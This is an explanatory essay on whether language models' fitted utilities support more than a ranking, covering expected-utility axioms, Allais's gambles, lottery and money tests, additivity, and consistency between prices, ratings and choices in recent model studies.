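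Maurice can reply that "staying at home" names two options, because staying at home is pleasant when the alternative was Rome but shameful when it was the mountains. If we separate the two, he has an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, home instead of the mountains.

The reply is reasonable in his case, but anyone could give it for any cycle of choices. Suppose a model picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. We can treat a compared with b and a compared with c as different options, and split b and c in the same way. That gives six options, each of which appears in only one choice, so no set of choices could form a cycle and every model would count as transitive.

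Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the letter in front of an option and the language of the question are not. This rule makes the axioms testable again, but it requires the researcher to judge what it is rational to care about before classifying choices as consistent or inconsistent.

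Researchers dispute such judgements even in the classic human case. *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (Mandel, 2014) found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", so the two descriptions of the disease programmes don't mean the same thing to them. When the wording was changed to "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared. Other researchers have still found an effect with exact wording, so this may not be the whole explanation.

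The experiments on language models raise the same question. Khan and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of job application letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and found significant differences on three of six cultural traits, such as individualism. An employer and an applicant have different interests, so they might reasonably prefer different letters, although Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial. Claude's higher ranking of debt in the Reddit context could also be reasonable if it was choosing the better subject for a post, since a story about owing a fortune may attract more readers than one about having it. In that case, we can learn little from its answers about how it ranks debt itself.

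The school essay is harder to defend in this way. Whether somebody modifies Claude's values or somebody dies doesn't depend on what Claude is writing, so a change of readers gives it no obvious reason to rank those events differently. It might have a reason to say something different about them, if it was guessing what a teacher expects. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or its guesses about what the user wants, and correctly argue that its choices depend on context either way. But forced choices alone don't show whether a model has five rankings or has one stable ranking and adapts its answers to the audience.

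Researchers can avoid making the axioms empty by deciding, before they see any answers, which differences in context make two outcomes distinct. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design of such experiments in advance, mainly to prevent selective reporting. Doing so would also prevent researchers from redescribing outcomes afterwards to remove an inconsistency. If researchers declare that an outcome is the same in a news article and a school essay, they must accept a change in its rank as a failure of invariance. If they declare the outcomes different, the change is not an inconsistency, but they need further evidence before they can use utilities fitted in one context to predict choices in the other.

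## Do choices between gambles or bundles support more than a ranking?

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are, even if it stays the same under every change of wording. Fitted utilities infer those distances from the noise in a model's choices and an assumption about the shape of that noise. Economists have an older method that needs neither and instead includes gambles among the options. Suppose someone ranks Paris above Rome and Rome above a remote village, but would give up a sure trip to Rome for a coin toss between the other two. If that person's choices obey certain axioms, Rome's utility is less than halfway from the village's to Paris's.

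### Reading utilities off gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem behind this method in 1944. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) restates it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. A gamble is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1, and a sure outcome is a gamble with a single entry. Mixing gambles p and r in the proportion α means playing p with probability α and r otherwise.

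The theorem needs four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same as before, except that they now cover every gamble over the outcomes.

*Continuity* means that if p is strictly better than q, and q is strictly better than r, then some mixture that gives p and r each a nonzero chance is better than q, and another such mixture is worse.

*Independence* means that if p is strictly better than q, and we mix both with any third gamble in the same proportion, the mixture with p is strictly better than the mixture with q. If p and q are equally good, so are the two mixtures.

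Continuity rules out outcomes so terrible that no reward makes up for even the smallest chance of them. (Li's version also covers the case where p and q tie, which is too strong because a mixture of p with something worse would then have to rank above p.) Independence means that a component two gambles share doesn't affect which of them is better.

Li's example uses the three destinations above. We give Paris, the best outcome, a utility of 1 and the village, the worst, a utility of 0. We then offer the traveller a choice between Rome for certain and a gamble between Paris and the village, and adjust the chance of Paris until they find the two options equally good. If that happens at 70%, Rome has a utility of 0.7. Suppose we add Oslo to the list and the same procedure gives it 0.4.

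We can use these numbers to predict choices we haven't yet observed. A coin toss between Paris and Oslo has an average utility of (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, so the traveller should find it exactly as good as Rome. This follows from the axioms. By independence, we can replace Oslo in the coin toss with a 40% chance of Paris, which the traveller finds equally good. The total chance of Paris is then 50% plus half of 40%, or 70%, which we already know is exactly as good as Rome.

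The coin toss also provides what Stevens required for an interval scale, a way to determine whether two intervals are equal. If a coin toss between x and z is as good as y, then y lies halfway between x and z in utility. Cubing every utility would preserve the ranking of the four destinations, but the coin toss would then average 0.532 and Rome would have 0.343, which would wrongly predict a preference for the coin toss.

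To see how far the numbers can vary, let v be any other utility function whose averages rank the gambles correctly. Since Rome equals a 70% chance of Paris, v(Rome) must be 0.7 × v(Paris) + 0.3 × v(village). The same reasoning applies to every outcome x, with u(x) in place of 0.7, so

v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a = v(Paris) − v(village) and b = v(village).

We can choose any values for the best and worst outcomes. This sets the unit and the zero and fixes all the other utilities, so the scale is an interval scale. Li correctly gives 2, 1.4 and 0 as an equivalent set of utilities for Paris, Rome and the village, but also gives 5, 3.5 and 1, which is a mistake. Those values put Rome 62.5% of the way from the village to Paris instead of 70%, so Rome's utility should be 3.8.

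Utilities obtained this way describe choices under risk, but they don't explain why the gaps between them have the sizes they do. Someone who takes $400 for certain over a coin toss for $1,000 may value each additional dollar less than the last, or may value every dollar equally and dislike taking chances. Both explanations lead to the same choices and therefore the same utilities.

### Allais's gambles

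Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms because many people violate it. The best-known examples go back to the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) discusses a version with four gambles. In the last column of the table, $4,000 has a utility of 1, $0 has a utility of 0, and $3,000 has an unknown utility u.

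| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | 80% | 0.8 |
| B | $3,000 | 100% | u |
| C | $4,000 | 20% | 0.2 |
| D | $3,000 | 25% | 0.25u |

When Kahneman and Tversky tested these gambles in the 1970s, most people preferred B to A and C to D. Preferring B to A requires u to be above 0.8. Preferring C to D requires 0.25u to be below 0.2, which means u is below 0.8, so no value of u fits both preferences. C amounts to a 25% chance of playing A, and D to a 25% chance of playing B, with nothing otherwise, so by independence anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

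A person with these preferences can still rank the gambles (B, A, C, D) and the amounts ($4,000, $3,000, nothing) completely and transitively. But their choices conflict about the gaps between the amounts. The step from nothing to $3,000 is more than four times as large as the step from $3,000 to $4,000 if u is above 0.8, and less than four times as large if u is below 0.8. One pair of choices supports the first claim and the other pair supports the second.

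Utilities measured from different gambles can disagree by a large amount. Chambers and Echenique describe a chooser who follows cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people distort probabilities before using them to weigh outcomes. The size of the distortions is estimated from experiments. This chooser finds $3,000 for certain as good as a 94% chance of $4,000, which gives $3,000 a utility of 0.94 on a scale where $0 is 0 and $4,000 is 1. But the same chooser finds a 25% chance of $3,000 only as good as a 19.8% chance of $4,000, which gives $3,000 a utility of 0.79. The gain in utility from $0 to $3,000 is about 15 times the gain from $3,000 to $4,000 according to the first comparison, and less than four times according to the second.

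A violation of independence rules out the interval scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides, but not every interval scale. Prospect theory, for example, has its own utility scale, on which $3,000 has 86% of the value of $4,000. Anyone who still wants to compare gaps in utility has to defend another theory of how probabilities affect choices.

The four gambles also don't prove that independence is the axiom at fault. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same choices by giving up completeness. In Levi's account, a person may have no settled ranking of two gambles, in which case choosing one doesn't reveal a preference. Forced choices hide these gaps, as they do for sure outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply without completeness either.

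### When the axioms almost hold

No real chooser satisfies an exact axiom in every case, so we need to know how much a small violation matters. The Allais violation is small in one respect. Chambers and Echenique show that, for the chooser just described, raising the chance of winning in gamble D from 25% to 27% is enough to make it better than C. That change would reconcile these four choices with expected utility.

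Their theorems generalise this idea by assigning utilities to gambles as well as outcomes. If the chooser finds a gamble as good as a chance p of the best outcome, the gamble's utility is p. Under the exact axioms, the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Chambers and Echenique allow the two to differ by less than a small number ε. They prove that there is then an expected utility scale that matches these utilities exactly for sure outcomes, and to within less than (k − 1)ε for a gamble with k possible outcomes.

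This means that coin tosses can reliably show which of two gaps is larger only if the gaps differ enough in size. A coin toss between x and z has a utility within ε of the halfway point, so if the gaps above and below y differ by more than 2ε, the choice between y and the toss will show which is larger. With ε at 0.02, the gaps must differ by more than 4% of the distance from the worst outcome to the best. If 500 outcomes are spread evenly over that distance, neighbours are 0.2% of it apart. Choices with this ε could support the claim that an asteroid impact is much further below a kayak than a kayak is below a cure for cancer, but not a claim about the spacing of kayaks, horses and bicycles.

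Relaxing the independence axiom itself gives a weaker guarantee. If mixing two equally good gambles with a third can shift the proportions by up to ε, the error in the utilities is below n²ε for a list of n outcomes. With three outcomes and an ε of 0.02, this bound is 0.18. With 500 outcomes, it is 250,000ε. Two utilities between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is only informative if ε is below 0.000004.

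Both theorems require ε to hold for all gambles, so checking four isn't enough. When a gamble offers a chance of winning a single prize, the prospect-theory chooser's valuations differ from expected utility by up to 0.1. Researchers could estimate ε for a language model by varying the probabilities in a gamble until the model is indifferent, as experimenters already do with people. The studies below don't do this, so none of them shows how large a gap has to be before we can trust it.

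### What the lottery test tests

Mazeika and colleagues asked their models about gambles, which they call lotteries. A standard lottery states its probabilities, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". An implicit lottery is an uncertain event whose probabilities the model has to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. They used the models' choices to fit a Thurstonian utility to each lottery, then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

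The average difference between the two numbers was smaller in more capable models. For implicit lotteries, its correlation with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly show the hallmarks of expected utility maximisers.

The difference is zero only if the model's choices between gambles obey the axioms, so that it has a utility scale based on gambles. The Thurstonian scale, which comes from noise, must also be a linear function of that gamble-based scale. The four axioms don't imply this second condition, because they don't involve noise.

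A model that always maximises the expected number of lives saved obeys every axiom, and its gamble-based utility is the number of lives. But if it distinguishes 100 lives from 110 only as reliably as 10 from 11, as people often do with loudness or weight, its Thurstonian utilities will grow with the logarithm of the number. This is realistic, since Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits their utilities for quantities very well.

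| Option | Gamble-based utility | Thurstonian utility |
|---|---|---|
| Save 1 life | 1 | 0 |
| Save 10 lives | 10 | 1 |
| Save 100 lives | 100 | 2 |
| Coin toss between saving 1 and saving 100 | 50.5 | 1.7 |

The model treats the coin toss as equal to saving 50.5 lives, so the toss has a Thurstonian utility of 1.7, the logarithm of 50.5. The average Thurstonian utility of its two outcomes is 1. The lottery test would therefore show an error of 0.7, more than a third of the utility range, even though the model always follows expected utility.

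A large error is therefore ambiguous, but an error close to zero across many lotteries would show that the fitted utilities are themselves a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, so the gaps between them are meaningful. An error that merely falls from small models to large ones is weaker evidence. Suppose that utilities are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that every lottery is a coin toss between two outcomes. A model that gives each lottery a random utility in the same range has an average error of 0.58. A model that gives each lottery a random utility between those of its two outcomes has an average error of 0.17. Most of the improvement from small models to large ones could therefore come from larger models treating a lottery as no better than its best outcome and no worse than its worst.

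A second experiment used 20 invented scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If utilities behave like expected values, the utilities of the starts should lie about 70% and 20% of the way from the bad ending's utility to the good ending's. The fit improved with capability too. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, the fit stayed poor, so a good fit is not automatic. This is better evidence that the larger models' utilities take probabilities into account, but it also relies on the Thurstonian spacing.

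To separate the two hypotheses, researchers could first estimate utilities from one set of gambles, without using the Thurstonian scale, and check whether those utilities predict choices between other gambles. They could then plot them against the Thurstonian utilities. If the predictions hold and the plot is a curve, the axioms justify the gaps between utilities on the gamble-based scale, but not those on the Thurstonian scale.

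### Tests with money

*Sparks of Rationality* comes closer to testing the axioms one by one. It tested continuity by offering models a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the sure sum to the gamble only once. The paper tested independence by comparing a model's choice between two gambles with its choice after both were mixed with a third. In the published example, one option is a 67% chance of $30 and the other is a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise give $10. The paper concludes that models that answer without reasoning often fail even basic requirements.

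The prompts in these two tests also contained the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain," so the tests measure whether a model can carry out a stated goal. In the example, one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens, so choosing correctly only requires recognizing that $30 is more than $20. Allais's gambles are difficult because they require trading a larger prize against a larger chance of winning, which the example does not. The tests of completeness and transitivity did include moral questions, such as whether a lie that saves a life is better than a truth that leads to a death, but those two axioms give only a ranking.

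A different experiment in the same paper did not specify a goal. The models chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning, whose expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply from one option to the other at the point where the expected values were equal. Its fitted utility for money was nearly linear, and it weighted probabilities nearly as stated. Without reasoning, models' choices often hardly depended on expected value.

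Dollars therefore provide a usable interval scale for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, at least for modest sums of money. The result may not extend much further. A reasoning model can multiply 40% by $50 and compare the product with $18, but it can't compare a 40% chance of a treaty with a guaranteed kayak this way unless it already has numerical values for both.

The paper also found that most of the models strongly avoided unknown probabilities. They nearly always chose to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that was half red rather than from one with an unstated mix, when the prize was the same. This doesn't violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which assume that the chooser knows the probabilities. But it complicates the use of implicit lotteries, which leave the probabilities unstated. A model might rank such a lottery below the average of its outcomes merely because the odds are unknown.

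When the probabilities are unstated, a researcher has to infer the model's beliefs as well as its utilities. Helzner studied how well choices reveal either. He assumed that a chooser is more likely to pick options with higher expected utility, and estimated a number, α, for how closely the choices follow expected utility. Choices are random at α = 0 and approach perfect maximisation as α grows. In an illustration, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled insurance claims and bet on urns at different temperature settings. The estimates of α varied with temperature in a clear pattern in two of the four combinations of model and task.

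Using realistic amounts of data from simulated choosers who obey the theory by construction, Helzner could recover α well but learned very little about the choosers' beliefs or utilities. This is because a choice that suggests a high utility can equally well suggest a high probability. Adding gambles with stated probabilities should in principle separate the two, but it narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. An interval scale is guaranteed to exist if a chooser obeys the axioms, but finding it may take far more gambles, or better chosen ones, than a typical study uses.

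*Revealed Rationality* proposes a way to test beliefs and utilities together without assuming a formula for noise. A model would divide a budget among securities that each pay out in only one possible state of the world, and the researcher would repeat the question with different prices. A theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito specifies exactly which patterns of purchases are compatible with some set of beliefs and some utility function for money in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. According to the paper, nobody seems to have run this test on a language model. The paper also says Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models "largely satisfy expected utility axioms", but the lottery test can't establish that much.

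Apart from Mazeika and colleagues' lotteries, these tests of expected utility mostly concern money or routine professional decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* includes a choice between saving one person for certain and a gamble that saves either three or five. But the gamble is better whatever happens, so the choice can't be used to measure the gaps in value between saving one, three and five lives. The disputed claims about model utilities concern lives, countries and the model's own fate. None of these studies reports a test of the independence axiom on such outcomes in which the model could have violated the axiom as people do with Allais's gambles.

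### The other independence

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models violate "independence", but it means the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about mixing gambles. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added to the menu. If a model picks coffee twice as often as tea, it should still do so when the menu also offers juice. A person can violate one condition and satisfy the other, since someone with Allais's preferences may be unaffected by the other options on the menu, and someone who obeys expected utility in every pair may be distracted by a third option.

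The study gave 12 models a choice between two financial portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. It then added a third with a lower return and more risk than either. A model scored 1 if its odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other didn't change, and less the more they changed. The third column of the table shows the change in odds that would produce some of these scores.

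| Model | Score | Change in odds | Effect of one percentage point of return on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 15 times | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 5.6 times | 0.38 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.50 | 3.0 times | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 1.5 times | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 1.2 times | 0.04 |

These effects are large for an option that no model should choose, but they partly reflect differences in units. The last column shows that Gemma 4's log-odds respond almost 40 times as strongly to an improvement in return as Llama 3.1 8B's. A distraction equivalent to one point of return would therefore lower Gemma 4's score much more than Llama's. The failure is still serious for noise-based scales, because it makes the gap between two options depend on which other options were offered.

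The same study also fitted an expected-utility formula to each model's choices, μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were averse to risk, with β ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. These values differ enough to change the predicted choice. The formula predicts that GPT-4o will take a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% over one with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and that GPT-4o mini will take the riskier one.

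The formula is the average of x − βx² over all possible returns x, so it is an expected utility. For the seven open models it explained 89% to 98% of the variation in log-odds. This close fit would suggest that a noise-based scale is linear in a gamble-based one, which the lottery test was meant to check, but the portfolios can't show whether the models follow this formula or one that penalises only σ². The second formula would probably fit almost as well, because σ² was as high as 3,025 in these portfolios while μ² never exceeded 324. A chooser who follows it violates the independence axiom, because mixing two gambles with different average returns creates extra variance that neither has alone.

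### Adding goods together

We can also compare gaps in value without gambles or probabilities if an option can contain two things at once. Suppose a model finds a bicycle with $500 exactly as good as a kayak with $200. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, the step in value from bicycle to kayak equals the step from $200 to $500. If the model also finds a kayak with $500 exactly as good as a horse with $200, the step from kayak to horse is the same size, so the kayak's value is halfway between those of the bicycle and the horse.

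We can test the assumption that values add. A preference for the kayak over the bicycle should persist whatever we add to both, and the kayak should still be halfway if we replace the sums of money with another pair of goods. Additivity fails when goods affect each other's value, as when a paddle is worth more to the owner of a kayak than to the owner of a horse.

Choosing bundles consistently is a much weaker condition. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods at various prices. If the model buys bundle x when it could have afforded y, its choice implies that it ranks x at least as high as y. Buying y later, when x is cheaper, contradicts that ranking. In four domains (risk, time, gifts to others, and food), the average consistency score was above 0.997, which means that shrinking the budgets by about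 0.3% in the calculation would typically remove the contradictions. Sydney Afriat proved that fully consistent purchases can be described by a utility function. But any increasing function of it describes the same purchases, so even a perfect score gives only a ranking of bundles.

A small experiment tested additivity directly in GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of its 12 tasks, five were pleasant or useful, such as designing a deep-sea creature, and five were harmful, such as planning to sabotage nuclear power plants. The other two were doing nothing and doing anything the model liked. The models chose between single tasks and then between sequences of two, and the experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each task and each sequence. A sequence's score correlated clearly, but far from perfectly, with the sum of its two tasks' scores.

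With this list, sums and sequence scores can correlate strongly even if the model doesn't add values at all. For example, a model might simply reject any sequence that contains a harmful task. If we leave out the two neutral tasks and score pleasant tasks 1, harmful tasks −1, acceptable sequences 1 and rejected sequences −1, the correlation is 0.80. Bradley–Terry scores also get their spacing from noise, so comparing them with sums has the same problem as the lottery test. A model's values could add up perfectly even if its fitted scores were a nonlinear function of them.

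Claude Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing, but rated sequences of those same tasks below it. If two tasks are each better than nothing and their values add, doing both must also be better than nothing. Stretching or compressing the scale can't fix this, because it wouldn't change the order. The model may have treated a second task as extra work, in which case the value of a sequence depends on its length as well as on the tasks in it.

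## Do different ways of asking give the same values?

Almost all the utilities so far have come from choices between outcomes, gambles or bundles. A researcher can also ask a model for a number, such as a rating or the most someone should pay for an option. If ratings, prices and choices all measure how much the model values the option, we should be able to convert one into another, as we can convert readings from a mercury thermometer into those from an alcohol one.

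How closely the results of two procedures must match depends on the scale. If both procedures only rank the options, the rankings must be the same, but any increasing curve can relate their numbers. If both give interval scales, the numbers must be related by an increasing straight line. If both give dollar values, those values should be equal. Economists call this requirement *procedural invariance*, and people often seem to violate it.

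### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between the bets in several pairs. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

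The students chose the safer bet in 51% of the pairs but gave it the higher price in 12%. In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the safer bet and then asked more for the riskier one. The opposite reversal happened in only 3%. The students' choices and prices ranked the bets differently, so no increasing curve could convert one into the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they can compare the chances and losses side by side. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. A larger prize in the riskier bet raised the price people gave that bet but didn't affect how often they chose it, while a larger possible loss affected choices but not prices.

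Such reversals can cost money. In an interview transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student who had chosen the safer bet three times gave final prices of 550 points for the riskier bet and 400 for the safer one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550, exchange it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy the safer one back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, three changed their answers only after hearing about this scheme, and two wouldn't change them at all.

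Random errors might explain some reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic ruled out a simple version of this explanation, in which everyone makes errors at the same rate, but error rates may differ between people. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the safer bet and always choose it, but their prices are so erratic that they price it higher only 55% of the time. The other 40% strongly prefer the riskier bet, and always choose it and price it higher. Overall, people then choose the safer bet 60% of the time but price it higher only 33% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed.

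In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) allowed for such differences and found that 80% to 90% of past experiments were compatible with stable preferences. When they compared choices and prices from the same people, assuming normally distributed noise, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 datasets. Choices were more cautious than prices in about half of the datasets and less cautious in the rest. People's choices and prices do seem to disagree, though not always in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

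A researcher can ask the same language model every question as many times as necessary, so differences between people don't complicate the tests.

### Working through a flight example

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers about flights, apartments and hotels fit a single set of dollar values. Each prompt described a user in a sentence or two, and the model judged on that user's behalf. One user, for example, cared most about keeping the trip short and would pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight.

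If a single set of dollar values exists, each flight x has a value U(x) to the user. An offer of that flight at price p is then worth U(x) − p. Ford and colleagues asked two kinds of question:

- A *price question* asks for the most the user would pay for x. The answer should be U(x).
- A *pair question* shows flight x at price p and flight y at price q, and asks how much to add to q to make the user indifferent. The answer should be [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]. It is negative if the second offer would have to become cheaper.

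The *cross-format test* compares a model's valuations of two separate options with its answer to a question about the pair. In an invented example, flight A takes 6.5 hours and costs $360, while flight B takes 5 hours and costs $450. The model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for A and $520 for B, which makes A worth $40 more than its price and B worth $70 more. The model should therefore answer the pair question with +$30, but it answers −$20. The two results differ by $50, or 12% of the average listed price, and favour different flights.

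The *path test* uses only pair questions. For example, flight M might take 5 hours 45 minutes and cost $400. If the model answers +$10 for A to M and −$15 for M to B, the two steps add up to −$5. The direct answer for A to B was −$20, a difference of $15.

Ford and colleagues also looked for the values that best fit all the answers. For the two price questions and the direct pair question, these values are about $417 for A and $503 for B. They miss each answer by about $17, an error of 4% of the average price. An error of 4% can therefore hide a reversal like the one in this example.

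### Results for six models

The study used three user descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotels, making nine groups of questions. The groups contained 300 questions in total, 60 about single items and 240 about pairs. Each model answered every question 15 times, in separate prompts that contained none of its earlier answers.

For every model, Ford and colleagues rejected the claim that all nine groups were consistent. Five models failed in every group, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The table shows the error left after fitting the best values, as a percentage of listed prices, and the share of comparisons that failed each test. A reversal is a cross-format comparison in which the model clearly favoured a different offer in each format.

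| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Failed path test | Failed cross-format test | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
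| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen failed the fewest comparisons but had the largest error for hotels, so we need to measure both how often a model fails and how large its error is. A model with erratic answers can pass a statistical test despite a large disagreement, because random variation could explain it. Qwen's remaining error was small enough to be noise for all three groups of apartment questions. A disagreement of only a few dollars can make a model with steady answers fail. Opus 4.8 failed the path test most often, yet its remaining error for apartments was the smallest in the table.

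The errors for hotels were four to nine times as large as those for flights, partly because three room values had to fit the answers to 23 questions in each hotel group, while 19 flight values had to fit the answers to 38. If the answers were equally noisy, this difference would make the hotel errors only about a third larger. The hotel offers were also more extreme, and included a half-star room at $1,000 a night, for which it is hard to imagine a sensible price adjustment.

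Disagreements along a path tended to grow as the steps became smaller. In a separate test of four paths, the average disagreement for GPT-OSS 120B was 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16. Four paths are too few to show a general rule, but the result suggests that adding up many small gaps may be an unreliable way to measure a large one.

### How a coherent buyer could fail the test

Ford and colleagues assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much the user has already spent. They acknowledge that this excludes wealth effects and tight budgets. Suppose a traveller has $1,000, would pay at most $400 for room X and $600 for room Y, and gets utility from leftover money equal to its square root. If X costs $100 and Y costs $320, X is $300 below the traveller's maximum and Y is $280 below, so the maximum prices favour X by $20. But the traveller prefers Y, and would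 still prefer it if it cost up to about $30 more. A reversal can therefore occur even when the traveller's choices follow a utility function.

The test can also fail when values from one format can be converted into values from the other. In the flight example, B is worth $120 more than A according to the price questions. According to the pair question it is worth $70 more, because B costs $90 more and would have to become $20 cheaper to match A. If the difference from price questions were always about 1.7 times the difference from pair questions, as it is here, both formats could be measuring one quantity in different units. The results are therefore evidence against a shared dollar scale, but they don't rule out every shared interval scale.

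Ford and colleagues did not ask people these questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the users they represent. Since people also give conflicting prices and choices, some inconsistency in the models wouldn't be surprising.

### From a user's values to a model's own

We can't tell from the study whether a model's own preferences fit a single scale, because a model may have consistent preferences and still be inconsistent about a user's. "Somewhat more" doesn't specify an amount, so the model has to estimate one separately for each prompt.

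Alexander and Kling (2026) found an even larger disagreement in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, another study of models as advisers. They asked models whether a household should support a yearly tax for five years to improve water quality. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes to $3,000 a year in all 60 answers. But when asked for the highest tax that a household with an income of $100,000 should accept, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 for nine versions of the policy. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern. A habit of answering yes might explain the votes, and Alexander and Kling didn't swap the order of the options to check. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, nearly always voted no at $3,000, but the study didn't ask them for a maximum.

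A dollar test would be hard to apply to a model's own preferences, because a model has no income to spend and a maximum price may mean little to it. Researchers have instead compared ratings with choices. In a study by Ren and colleagues, described in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence about good and bad states in language models, models rated conversations and also compared them in pairs. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.47 over 42 models, with better agreement in larger, more capable models. At that average, knowing one measure reduces the typical error in predicting the other by only 12%.

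The Center for AI Safety, whose website presents the same study, also reports an experiment with inputs designed to be chosen over alternatives in forced choices. These inputs also changed the models' self-reports and the sentiment of their replies, which the Center takes as evidence that all three measures reflect one underlying quantity. This suggests that the measures have a common cause, but they could still rank ordinary conversations differently, and a correlation of 0.47 implies that they often do.

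Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment and their choice of conversation topics. They found notable agreement, but it was stronger in some models and conditions than in others.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared four procedures on the same 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over the use of AI. They tested 35 configurations of models that anyone can download, from families such as Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Twenty were chat or instruct versions and 15 were base models.

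Each model first rated possible responses one at a time, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It then chose between two responses at a time, with each pair shown in both orders. Next it wrote its own answer without seeing any options. Finally, it chose between its own answer and each of the responses it had rated, again in both orders.

The ratings predicted the choices fairly well. Chetvergov and colleagues gave a pair a score of 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and ½ if the ratings were tied. Random choices would average 0.5. Ten configurations met all the study's requirements for a reliable result, and their median score was 0.73. The best was Qwen3.6 27B, at 0.86. Seven others also scored above 0.5 but failed at least one requirement, and 18, mostly base models, gave too few usable answers to score.

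Ties pull these scores towards 0.5. If 40% of pairs were tied, for example, a score of 0.73 would mean that the model chose the higher-rated response in 88% of the rest. The result is good evidence that ratings and choices put responses in partly the same order in these ten configurations, but it doesn't show that they place responses the same distance apart. To test that, researchers could check whether choices become more one-sided as the gap between two ratings grows. This would require choice probabilities, and the study took only one answer to each question, at temperature 0.

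The models also preferred their own answers. Each comparison scored 1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the alternative in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the requirements had positive average scores, with a median of 0.79. But the models may just have preferred fuller answers, since the prompt for the free answer asked for a reason as well as an action and didn't limit the model to the listed actions. Comparing each answer with one that another model wrote for the same prompt would help to test this.

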